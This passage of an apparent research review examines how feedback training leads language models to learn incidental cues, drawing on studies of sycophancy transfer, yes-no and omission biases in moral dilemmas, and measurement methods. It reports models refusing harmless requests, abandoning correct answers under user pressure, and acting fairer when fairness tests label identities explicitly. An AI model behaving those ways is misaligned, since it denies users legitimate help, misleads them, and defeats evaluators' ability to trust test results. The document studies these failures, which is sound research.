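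When no training example separates the true reason for approval from an incidental feature, the model's own tendencies determine which one it learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example for comparisons. An approver who wants a big box always prefers a large red one to a small blue one, so a reward model can fit every verdict by colour.

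### Planted cues in language models

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of experiment to language models. They trained Llama models of three sizes on examples with an incidental pattern planted in either 10% or 90% of them, then tested the models on more varied questions. They compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which imitates the preferred answers, and KTO, which learns from single answers marked as good or bad. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three sizes, first with the pattern in 10% of training examples and then in 90%.

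| Pattern in the preferred answers | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: contains a set word, such as "the" | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Maths: the result is between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Questions about a document: contains a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Questions about a document: the answer comes late in the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
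| Questions about a document: the answer is "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |

Planted words and dates had almost no effect on accuracy. Accuracy fell most when the preferred answer was always "no answer", which taught the SFT models to decline questions they could have answered. The DPO models were much less affected. Fine-tuning a model on approved moral decisions that are mostly refusals might have a similar effect.

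These results are weaker evidence about weights than they seem, because a model could add a date to every answer without becoming less accurate. The comparison between methods is also uneven, since the SFT models went through the data three times, at a learning rate nearly seven times that of DPO, while the DPO and KTO models went through it once. With one trained model for each combination of size, method and dataset, differences of a point or two could be chance.

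There is also evidence that language models can learn the right weights from whole choices. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice, such as between two flats. The options differed in five attributes, and each character had its own randomly chosen weights for those attributes. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on 50 choices per character, without stating the weights. They then had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the weights the models had learned. The estimates correlated with the true weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the smaller model.

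Plunkett and colleagues did not try to mislead the models. They varied only the five attributes between options and stated each one openly, so the models did not have to infer something like urgency from a hurried message. The result suggests that holistic verdicts can be enough when the relevant features are easy to read and nothing else accompanies them.

### A trait that no single pair reveals

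In the experiments above, a person who knew what to look for could find the incidental feature in the training examples. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a case where this seems impossible. They measured how often OLMo 3, an openly documented language model with 7 billion parameters, gave up a correct answer when the user objected. The test used 1,000 factual questions and 11 objections, ranging from "Are you sure?" to flat statements that the answer was wrong. The model did so 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

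Nearly half of the DPO data came from a simple recipe. A large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred response, and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected response. The true reason for each label is therefore known exactly: the larger model wrote that response. The reward that best explains such labels is

$$r(y) = \ln \frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

where *p* with the subscript *C* is the probability that the model behind the preferred responses would write response *y*, and *p* with the subscript *R* is the same for the model behind the rejected ones. This reward favours anything the larger model does more often than the smaller one, good or bad. The larger model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often.

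A model trained on this part of the data alone gave in 35% of the time. Swapping the labels, so that the small model's responses were preferred, lowered the rate to 0.6%. Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates of giving in accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the trained models' rates. Six other methods that learn from both good and bad examples raised the rate at least as much as DPO did. Training the model only to imitate the preferred responses raised it less than half as much, which fits the idea that the model learns from the difference between the two writers.

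Yet the data contained almost nothing that looked like giving in. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and a user corrected a fact in only 11. In those 11, both responses did as the user asked. Shapira and colleagues propose instead that biased approvers reward agreement and training then amplifies it. To test that, Blank and colleagues had an AI model rate how far each response endorsed the user's position. About 6% of the preferred responses endorsed it, as did about 6% of the rejected ones. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false claim by the user, it was the preferred one just 10.6% of the time. Shapira and colleagues' mechanism may well operate elsewhere, but it doesn't explain this rise.

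Blank and colleagues also tried filtering out the pairs in which the difference between the two responses, as represented inside the model, most closely matched the change that DPO had made to the model's behaviour. Removing the 60,000 closest matches made no difference, although in earlier work removing 30,000 had eliminated 63% of another unwanted behaviour. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so the signal appears to be spread thinly over the whole dataset. Changing who wrote the responses worked better. The rate rose less than half as much when an AI judge picked the preferred and rejected responses from a pool of 23 models.

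It is less certain which trait transferred. Several of the objections are orders, such as "Correct yourself immediately", and a large model presumably follows orders more reliably than a tiny one. So the trained model may have learned to follow orders, with giving in as a side effect. That would also explain why the swapped labels made it so stubborn. In either case, the model learned a trait that the developers never chose to reward, from responses they preferred for their quality.

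### How much carries over to moral verdicts

The robot experiments show that a reward model can learn from an approver who is never wrong, agree with that approver on 97% of new pairs, and still be a terrible guide once another model is trained to maximise its score. None of this is specific to robots, so a high score on moral verdicts held back from training is poor evidence that a model has learned the right reasons.

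The experiments are much weaker evidence of how often this happens. Tien and colleagues chose tasks that showed the problem, so success rates of 1% or 10% are not estimates for a typical task. Their reward models also started with random weights and had to learn what a scratch is from coordinates. A language model trains on a lot of text about emergencies and consent before anyone judges its decisions, which should make those features easier to learn. But that text also includes many formal letters, so the incidental features become easier to learn too, and the robot experiments don't show which effect is larger.

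Moral verdicts also have no agreed formula for the true reward. Researchers can choose one and then check whether a model learns it. Plunkett and colleagues chose one for flats, and Moya and colleagues do so in a hotel experiment that tests a remedy. Researchers could do the same with a moral rule such as "answer the more urgent request first". But where approvers disagree about whether a feature such as nationality should count, researchers can't compute a success rate until someone settles the question.

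The study of OLMo 3 comes closest to the moral case because it involves a real training process and a trait with some moral importance, whether a model sticks to the truth under pressure. But it covers only factual multiple-choice questions and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. A model that abandons a correct answer about chemistry when a user objects might still refuse to help with a forgery when the user objects. That would need to be tested separately.

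## Incidental features in language models' moral judgments

The researchers in those experiments set the reason for approval, but outsiders studying a commercial chatbot can't. Instead, they look for incidental features that change the finished model's moral judgments, and then ask whether feedback training is responsible.

In the best-known study of this kind, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared language models with people on realistic dilemmas. They found that the models leaned towards doing nothing and towards answering "no", and concluded that chat training had probably caused both.

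### Doing nothing and saying "no"

Cheung and colleagues first gave 22 problems to 285 Americans and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow a medically assisted suicide or report unethical practices (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group. In the dilemmas, the models recommended inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule. People also have omission bias, a preference for harm through inaction over equal harm through action, but it was stronger in the models.

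In the group problems, the models looked more altruistic than people, but only when altruism required no action, according to figures in 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required none, as when someone stays in a hated job that helps many people. An approver who rewarded such answers for their generosity would have rewarded inaction too.

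The bias towards "no" can make a model contradict itself when a question is reworded. In one dilemma, someone is on an important call when a roommate has a serious problem. The model answers "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, and "no" again when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help. Cheung and colleagues found the bias in a second study, with reworded dilemmas and 474 people, and in a third, with 491 people and everyday conflicts adapted from the online forum Reddit. In the Reddit study, the average gap between "yes" and "no" wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models.

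To find the source of the biases, the fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one with pretraining only, one that Meta had trained for chat, and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chat version showed strong biases. Maier told Dolan that these came from efforts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour. In the abstract of the preprint, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), chat fine-tuning is described only as the likely source.

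### What the comparison can attribute to approval

Centaur is a useful control because it shows that fine-tuning doesn't always create these biases. But it was trained on people's choices, which alone should make it answer more like a person, so it is a weaker control than it looks.

Chat training also combines several methods. Meta trained Llama 3.1 in repeated rounds, each of which included both imitation of selected answers and DPO. The fourth study compares the model before and after all these rounds, so it can't separate the effect of verdicts from the effect of the imitated answers. A cleaner test would compare the model just before and just after DPO, or train two copies on the same responses with different labels. Blank and colleagues ran both tests on models' tendency to give in to a user's objections, and their results suggest that preference training contributes to it. Nobody appears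 to have done the same for omission bias.

Another difficulty is that the pretrained model may have had the bias without showing it. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, describes models' answers with a formula that makes the problem clear:

$$p_{\pm} = \sigma\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right)$$

Here θ is the model's view of a course of action, from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly in favour). Huang measures θ separately with rating scales. The probability that the model endorses the course is *p*₊ when endorsing it means answering "yes", and *p*₋ when endorsing it means answering "no". The bias due to wording is *m*, which is negative for a model biased toward "no", and *s* is how much the model hedges.

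Consider a model that has no view either way, with *m* at −0.3. If *s* is 0.2, the model endorses the course of action 18% of the time when endorsing it means answering "yes" and 82% of the time when it means answering "no". If *s* is 0.95, the highest value Huang found, the rates are 42% and 58%. The pull toward "no" is the same in both cases, but the observed gap in endorsement shrinks from 64 percentage points to 16.

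Pretrained models hedge a lot. Shaw and colleagues tested three small models before and after chat training on scenarios with a clearly better option, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run rather than ignoring them. The pretrained versions chose the better option 65% to 72% of the time, compared with 96% to 98% for the chat versions. Chat training could therefore make a bias visible just by making a model more decisive.

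Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, partly answered this objection by looking inside the models. They used multiple-choice questions with correct answers, not moral dilemmas, and added misleading cues, such as a user's remark that the answer is C. They counted how often a model answered the plain question correctly but switched to the suggested answer when the cue was added. The pretrained Llama 3.1 switched 11 times and the chat version about 5,950 times. In the Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families, the pretrained model made 1% to 4% as many switches as the chat version. These are counts, so a pretrained model that got fewer plain questions right had fewer chances to switch.

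The researchers also tested whether a model's internal activity distinguished the questions on which the chat version gave way from those on which it did not. This signal was three to five times as strong in the chat versions as the cue-specific signal in the pretrained versions. If the pretrained models had the same bias and merely hedged, their internal activity should show a stronger trace of it.

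The fifth family, Qwen 2.5, was an exception. Its pretrained version switched about 5,580 times, compared with 3,680 for the chat version. Qwen's developers had used earlier chat models to filter its pretraining text and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues point to this as a possible reason but could not test it. If they are right, even a pretrained model may carry the effects of feedback given to its predecessors, and comparisons like the one with Llama will become harder to interpret.

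### One "no", several biases

When a model answers "no", it gives a verdict, but it also uses a particular word and picks an option in a particular position. Huang separated these influences by asking whether the model approved or opposed a course of action, changing which answer came first, and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. The study ran 1.35 million trials, covering up to 20 dilemmas and ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna.

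In the table, the overall gap is the sum of the pulls of word and position. A negative number means a pull towards "no" or towards the option printed last. In the final column, which comes from the tests with neutral labels, a positive number means the model tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, whether approval or opposition. The largest possible pull is 1.

| Model, without extended reasoning | Overall yes-no gap | Word | Position | Affirming the question |
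|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 had the largest overall gap of any model but almost no tendency to reject what the question proposed. Its answers favored a particular word and a particular position on the page. GPT-5.6-Luna would pass an ordinary yes-no test, but with neutral labels it had a strong tendency to affirm what the question proposed. Claude Sonnet 5 had a similar tendency of about +0.3.

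This makes it less convincing that the "no" bias comes from approvers rewarding cautious advice, since a model trained that way should reject risky proposals whatever the answers are called. A bias towards the word itself looks more like a habit of phrasing, perhaps from training on many refusals. It also appears outside moral questions. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models favoured "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement. Replacing neutral A and B options with "yes" and "no" raised the number of English answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Huang tested only finished models, so the results can't show which stage of training produced any of these biases.

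Forcing a yes-no answer may also exaggerate the problem. When Huang let models state a decision in their own words, they committed to one course in 97.5% of responses. Two AI judges from different companies agreed on 99.3% of the responses that both scored, and the decisions had a typical correlation of 0.87 with the models' ratings. So a user who asks an open question may get steadier advice than the yes-no figures suggest.

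Measuring omission bias raises a related problem. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, wrote 218 dilemmas in two versions each. In one, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road, and a friend can put it down humanely. The friend will do so only if the driver asks in the first version, and unless the driver objects in the second. Lee and colleagues count it as omission bias if a model answers "no" both to asking and to objecting, which leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and to die quickly in the second.

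The rate was 6% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, 12% for Grok 4.3, 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 55% for Gemma 3 12B, the highest of 13 models. Gemini answered "yes" to both questions in 23% of the dilemmas, which makes its low rate less impressive. The rates also overstate the bias in ordinary dilemmas, because the researchers kept only dilemmas on which simulated followers of different moral theories disagreed. The eight models in the main test averaged 30% on the selected dilemmas and 17% on a random sample from the whole pool.

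In both versions of each dilemma, doing nothing means answering "no". A model that tends to answer "no" whatever the question would therefore score high on omission bias, and Sonnet 4.5 may be an example. If causing harm is worse than allowing it, answering "no" to both versions isn't always a mistake. Lee and colleagues don't claim that either action or inaction is morally better.

Some of the bias seems to come from answering too quickly. When Lee and colleagues had the models reason first, the average rate fell from 30% to 14%, although double "yes" answers rose from 6% to 14%. When the models first gave a tentative answer and then argued against it, the rate rose to 40%. Lee and colleagues suspect that the models rationalise an early "no".

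### Stories that should not matter

Shaw and colleagues placed the emotional stories and images described earlier before moral questions. These are further removed from the question than its yes-no wording. In one unpleasant story, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve at a railway station. The word "Later" then introduces the moral scenario. The table gives the percentage of choices that followed a moral rule in clear-cut scenarios.

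| Model | No story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, pretrained | 72.3 | 71.4 | 67.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, chat-trained | 96.2 | 75.7 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3 4B, pretrained | 65.5 | 60.2 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, chat-trained | 98.0 | 98.8 | 86.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, pretrained | 72.3 | 64.8 | 62.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B, chat-trained | 97.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 98.8 |

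Shaw and colleagues' main finding is a shift of about 30 points, but it comes from one small model, Llama, and mood accounts for less than a third of it. Llama lost 20 points after even a neutral story, such as one about brushing out a hairdo after a party. Qwen shows a clearer emotional effect, with a gap of nearly 13 points between neutral and unpleasant stories. GPT-4.1's choices barely changed. Images, which the researchers tested on two small models, shifted choices by at most about two points.

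The same stories affected judgments of other people. Qwen's average probability of calling an everyday action wrong rose from 12% to 33% after an unpleasant story. GPT-4.1's rose from 29% to 33%, but a neutral story raised it to 35%, so the unpleasantness explains little of that increase.

It is unclear whether feedback training caused this. All three pretrained models had already shifted by 5 to 10 points. Chat training then made Llama and Qwen more sensitive to unpleasant stories and Gemma less so. Shaw and colleagues found no consistent pattern, which is unsurprising with only three small models.

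Llama's results look more like confusion than a change of values. A model that loses track of the scenario will guess more often, which greatly reduces its accuracy if it would otherwise be right 96% of the time but changes little if its choices were already split almost evenly. In difficult dilemmas, an unpleasant story lowered Llama's rate of choosing the rule-following action by only five points, from 56%. Reasoning also reduced the effect in a test of Qwen on 50 clear-cut scenarios, from about seven points to about one.

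### How someone tells the story and asks the question

Real requests for advice are longer and messier than these scenarios. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault. The study tested whether GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B gave different verdicts after changes to the posts or the instructions.

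| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None: the same post again | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail changed or added, or a sentence removed | 7.5% |
| A remark suggesting who was to blame | 10.8% |
| The story retold without the forum's language, in the first or third person | 24.3% |
| The model explains before giving its verdict | 22.8% |
| The model gives open advice, which another model classifies | 55.0% |

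Trivial details changed no more verdicts than repetition did. Retelling the story had a much larger effect, and even a first-person version without the forum's language changed 21% of verdicts. Models may have learned from Reddit threads which verdicts usually follow posts in the forum's style, in which case the cue comes from pretraining text.

For the last two rows, van Nuenen and Sachdeva drew equal numbers of posts for each main verdict. That over-represents posts with the verdict "everyone" or "no one", on which models waver most, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the others. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" alone changed models' judgments. They concluded that some earlier findings about models' morals no longer stand.

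The Reddit results don't fit well with the simple explanation that models have learned to please the user. One poster had tried to talk a girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea because caffeine made her anxious. When the researchers replaced the post's closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched to blaming the poster. Across all posts, this kind of self-defence raised the share of verdicts against the poster by 1.9 percentage points.

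The same models, however, blamed the narrator only 9% of the time when giving open advice, compared with 38% when they had to choose a verdict. Approval from chat users might well have taught them to be supportive in conversation without making them lenient when judging. The study did not compare them with pretrained models, so this is only a guess.

### Where approved behaviour may have spread

Refusals are the clearest case of a good behaviour becoming attached to a surface cue. A model should decline to help with a murder, and requests for such help often contain the word "kill". In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. With its standard instructions, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of these requests. The researchers attributed this mainly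 to oversensitivity to particular words.

An experiment that varied the training provides unusually good evidence about why models refuse harmless requests. In 2023, Federico Bianchi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on different numbers of safe example answers. A few hundred examples made the models much safer, but too many made them refuse harmless requests that superficially resembled harmful ones. The models were trained to imitate these answers rather than on verdicts, so the fault doesn't depend on approval as such. It requires only training data in which alarming words and refusals go together, which approved refusals would also supply.

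Needless refusals persisted after Llama 2, as Zhehao Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 when they tested 29 models on requests that only sounded harmful. In 2026 Huang had to analyse two veterinary dilemmas separately because some companies' models refused to answer them, although this alone doesn't show that particular words caused the refusals.

Raluca Fulgu and Valerio Capraro reported in 2024 that GPT-4 rated abusing a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse as more acceptable than abusing a woman. It also agreed with a woman using violence against a man for that purpose, but disagreed with a man using violence against a woman. GPT-4 did not show this asymmetry for torture, or when the researchers asked it directly to rank moral violations.

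Fulgu and Capraro suggest that efforts at inclusivity had unintended effects. On this account, approvers rewarded firm condemnation of violence against women, and the model learned to react to the victim's sex as well as the topic. The model may instead have picked up a human bias, since Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues found in 2016 that people are also less willing to harm women than men. But a general reluctance to harm women should apply to torture as well as abuse. The model's different responses to the two fit better with it having learned from particular topics, because abuse is more central to public debate about gender. The evidence is indirect because Fulgu and Capraro had no access to GPT-4 before its feedback training.

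Xu, Zhu and Yan tested nine models and found biases concerning protected attributes, such as sex or race, in all of them. Across 50,400 trials, the preferences varied with the type of model and the dilemma, and open-source models favoured marginalised groups more strongly. Developers largely share the same web text, so differences in feedback may explain some of this variation, but differences in how developers filter that text may also contribute.

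### Pretraining text, human bias and poor reading

One rival to the feedback account is that fine-tuning only brings out biases that pretraining has already created. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes a direct test that swapped fine-tuning datasets between pretrained models. If the biases came from the fine-tuning data, they should have followed the data, but they mostly stayed with the pretrained model.

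That result is compatible with the comparison of Llama versions, because chat training may be needed for a bias to appear while pretraining determines which one. But the swapped datasets contained answers to imitate, and the biases were general errors of reasoning and choice. Training on verdicts about moral decisions could have different effects, and swapping preference datasets between models would be a good test.

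Shaw and colleagues propose a specific way that pretraining could produce the effect of unpleasant stories. In ordinary text, a bad experience often serves as an excuse for behaving badly. They gave the model a story told in the second person and then asked what it would do. Qwen's written reasoning included the possibility that the user might be in a bad mood. Qwen may have been predicting what such a person would do, which is a poor basis for moral advice even though it is a reasonable response to a story.

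Models could have copied omission bias from people, who have it too, and optimization could then have enlarged it. Copying doesn't easily explain the models' bias towards "no", which Cheung and colleagues' participants lacked. But approvers judge a chatbot's answers rather than answering dilemmas themselves, and someone who would intervene in a friend's crisis might still prefer a chatbot that advises against it. Comparing models with people who answer the same dilemmas would miss this preference.

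*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) provides further evidence that models don't faithfully copy people's moral judgments. Sauter and Schirmer added details to difficult dilemmas that arguably ought to matter: the benefits of breaking a rule, vivid suffering, or the fact that the person affected was a relative. Across 22 models, most of the resulting shifts were 5 to 15 points towards breaking the rule. On average, the models responded most to stated benefits and least to family ties. In a small survey of 132 people, family ties produced the largest shift (12 points) and stated benefits the smallest (8 points).

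Sauter and Schirmer took their dilemmas from the same collection as Shaw and colleagues' difficult dilemmas, where irrelevant stories moved choices by at most about five points. The two studies used different models and measures, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that models respond more to details that plausibly matter than to irrelevant ones.

*Who Gets the Kidney?*, by John Dickerson, Hadi Hosseini and colleagues, found that language models allocating kidneys ranked patients' attributes very differently from the way people do. The models also rarely expressed indecision, even when they could toss a coin. One option in a preference pair is always marked as better, so training on these pairs gives a model little practice at being indifferent, although the study doesn't test whether this explains the lack of indecision.

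The remaining alternative explanation is that models misread the case. Daniel Kilov and colleagues tested this by comparing six models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. They scored how well each identified the morally relevant features, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a judgment and noticed missing information. The models generally did better than the ordinary people on standard short cases, which contain little besides the relevant facts and so leave the model little to sort out. When the researchers hid the relevant facts among irrelevant details, the models lost this advantage, and several did significantly worse than people.

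Differences between large and small models also point to reading as a cause. Lee and colleagues found omission bias in 49% of dilemmas for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 11% for the 70-billion-parameter version. The larger model also had the lower rate in the Gemma (30% against 55%) and Qwen (17% against 27%) families. They caution that the models in each pair may also have been trained differently. But if models in the same family learned from similar feedback, that feedback alone can't explain the fourfold difference between the Llama models.

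Approval could still contribute to omission bias even if poor reading is part of the cause. In the relief example, an assistant that misread urgency put weight on formality even though its approver never made a mistake. A small model that can't tell which outcome is better for the deer might likewise rely on inaction as a cue if approved answers often involved it. A model that reads better would then learn less omission bias from the same verdicts, as the Llama figures suggest.

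## Tests that reveal which features a model values

Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how much weight a model puts on each feature, and the yes-no studies showed how easily a measurement can pick up something else. The usual score, accuracy on cases held back from training, hardly helps. In the relief archive, where urgency and formality agree in 90% of pairs, it is

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.9\,a + 0.1\,e$$

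where *a* is the share of correct choices in the pairs that agree and *e* is the share in the exceptions. The assistant that goes by formality alone scores 90%, but so does one that ignores formality and misreads urgency in one pair out of ten. A larger set of held-back cases would only measure the same 90% more precisely. If just 1% of pairs were exceptions, the formality rule would score 99% and beat most assistants that really judge urgency.

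Reporting *a* and *e* separately would expose the formality rule, but only someone who already suspected formality could sort the pairs. Tests of models' moral judgment seldom go this far. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers reporting such tests. Of these, 52 compared models' verdicts with a reference answer, and only 23 examined how models weigh the relevant features. Almost all the papers used cases written to make the relevant features stand out, so models did not have to separate them from irrelevant ones, a task Kilov and colleagues found difficult for models.

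### Changing one feature

The simplest way to measure how much weight a model gives a feature is with minimal pairs, which are two versions of a case that differ only in that feature. A tester gives the model both versions of many cases and counts how often the decision changes and in which direction. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues did this in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) with up to 2,500 synthetic loan applications, using a language model to write the versions. Google's Gemma 3 12B approved applications with a formal tone 3.3 percentage points more often than informal ones with the same finances. For the larger Gemma 3 27B, the difference was 4.4 points.

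Models sometimes give different answers to the same question, so some decisions will change by chance. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues used, allows for this by comparing the changes in the two directions:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Here *b* is the number of applications the model approves only in the formal version, and *c* is the number it approves only in the informal version. Suppose *b* is 60 and *c* is 20 out of 1,000 applications. Formality then raises the approval rate by 4 percentage points, and the statistic is 20. By chance alone, it would exceed 20 less than once in 100,000 tests. If *b* and *c* were both 40, the same number of decisions would have changed, but they would not be evidence of an overall preference for either tone.

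A change of 4 percentage points can come from a large weight on formality, because most applications may be so strong or so weak that formality can't affect the outcome. If one application in ten is a close call and formality decides 40% of those, the overall effect is 4 points. The same model would show an effect of 40 points in a test made up only of close calls.

Minimal pairs mostly go wrong when the edit changes more than the tester intended. A formal rewrite of a hurried letter may also be clearer, or leave out a detail that showed how desperate the writer was. Arcuschin and colleagues had another language model check the edits, and it rejected 42% of the proposed features because their edits changed something else. Only 80% of its ratings were within one point of human ratings, so it probably missed some faulty edits. A neutral edit is a useful control. Without their neutral stories,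 Shaw and colleagues could have mistaken Llama's general confusion for a reaction to unpleasantness.

### Varying several features at once

A factorial design varies several features together, so that one set of cases gives an estimate for each. The usual estimate is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the average decision in cases with a feature minus the average decision in cases without it:

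$$\Delta_j = \frac{\sum_k \mathbf{1}[T_{jk}=1]\,Y_k}{\sum_k \mathbf{1}[T_{jk}=1]} - \frac{\sum_k \mathbf{1}[T_{jk}=0]\,Y_k}{\sum_k \mathbf{1}[T_{jk}=0]}$$

*Y* is the probability that the model approves of the action in case *k*. *T* is 1 if case *k* has feature *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The bold **1** counts only the cases that meet the condition in brackets. If a model approves of an action in 60% of cases where the harm was inevitable and 45% of cases where it was avoidable, the AMCE of inevitability is 15 percentage points.

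*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to 62 moral stories from four psychology papers. In one story, a teenager is about to set off explosives by accident, and the only way to save a crowd is to drop a cinderblock on his head. Experts labelled each story on five features, including whether the harm was inevitable, whether it was a means or a side effect, and whether the person acting also benefited. For each story, the researchers asked 25 people and a range of language models the same questions.

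When models could answer "yes", "no" or "ambiguous", overall agreement with people rose from 27% for GPT-2 XL to 42% for GPT-4, but the AMCEs showed that the models still weighed the features differently from people. People are generally more willing to accept harm as a side effect than as a means, but no model clearly shared this tendency. People in the study were more likely to approve of actions that also saved the person acting, whereas GPT-4 and ChatGPT leaned towards actions that benefited others. Nie and colleagues point out that developers may prefer this, since a model has no life to save.

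These models are old, and the stories don't separate the effects of the features well. The formula isolates a feature's effect only if the rest of the case doesn't vary with that feature. Testers normally ensure this by combining features at random, but Nie and colleagues took existing stories from different papers. If the stories with inevitable harm also happened to involve larger crowds, the estimate for inevitability would include some of the effect of crowd size. Five features with two values each have 32 combinations, so 62 stories can't cover them evenly enough to rule this out.

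Even a perfectly balanced design gives an average, so Kagan's objection still applies, and that average depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a model favours citizens by 40 points when it works for a consulate but shows no preference when it assigns hospital beds. A test with equal numbers of both cases gives an AMCE of 20 points, and a test with one consulate case in ten gives 4 points, but neither figure describes how the model behaves in either setting.

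Testers can address this by estimating the effect in each setting and subtracting one estimate from the other. In a balanced design, estimating that difference as precisely as an average effect takes about four times as many cases. Ten features also form 45 pairs that might interact, so testers usually have to choose which interactions to look for.

### Breaking the usual pairing

Testers can also use realistic cases but change how often the incidental feature accompanies the relevant one. Langosco and colleagues did this by moving the coin, and Moya and colleagues did it by reversing the incidental features in a simulation. For the relief assistant, the tester would collect pairs of requests in which formality does not predict urgency, then pairs in which the more urgent request is usually the informal one.

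The table gives the percentage of correct choices for three assistants. Each reads the urgency gap with a normally distributed error of variance 1, as in the earlier calculations, but the first does not use its reading.

| What the assistant goes by | Formality agrees with urgency in 90% of pairs | In 50% | In 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality alone | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| Its own reading of urgency | 84 | 84 | 84 |
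| The combination that does best in the archive | 93 | 72 | 51 |

The third assistant's score falls steadily as the pairing weakens, which would be hard to explain if it had given formality no weight.

Accuracy might also fall because hastily written emergencies are harder to understand. A tester can check this with pairs in which both requests are informal. The third assistant gets 84% of those right but only 46% of the exceptions, where the less urgent request is the more formal one. Difficulty can't explain that gap if the informal requests are equally hard to read in both sets. Testing with these exceptions also covers only the feature that the tester chose to separate from urgency, so an assistant that passes might still rely on the letterhead.

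### When an explicit label gives the test away

Some incidental features come from how a test is worded. Fairness tests usually state a person's race or gender, as in "an Asian woman", while in ordinary use a model often has to infer it. If developers rewarded fair decisions mostly in cases with such labels, a model could learn to be careful when it sees a label rather than whenever a person's identity might sway its decision. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) call this behaviour performative compliance and test 14 models for it.

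The researchers wrote 100 everyday dilemmas in three forms. The neutral form gives no identities. The direct form lists four people, such as an Asian man and a Hispanic woman, and asks what should be done if the person in the dilemma is a specific one of them. The third form replaces the list with a logic puzzle that has only one solution, so the model has to work out who is who. Human raters had marked which option was better for the person in the dilemma, so the researchers could count how often adding an identity turned a model's decision against that person and how often it turned the decision in the person's favour.

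With the hardest puzzles, decisions turned against the person 4.4 percentage points more often than with explicit labels, while changes in the person's favour rose by only 0.9 points. The models solved nearly all the puzzles, so they weren't confused about identities. Shafiei and colleagues conclude that tests with explicit labels overstate how fair models are.

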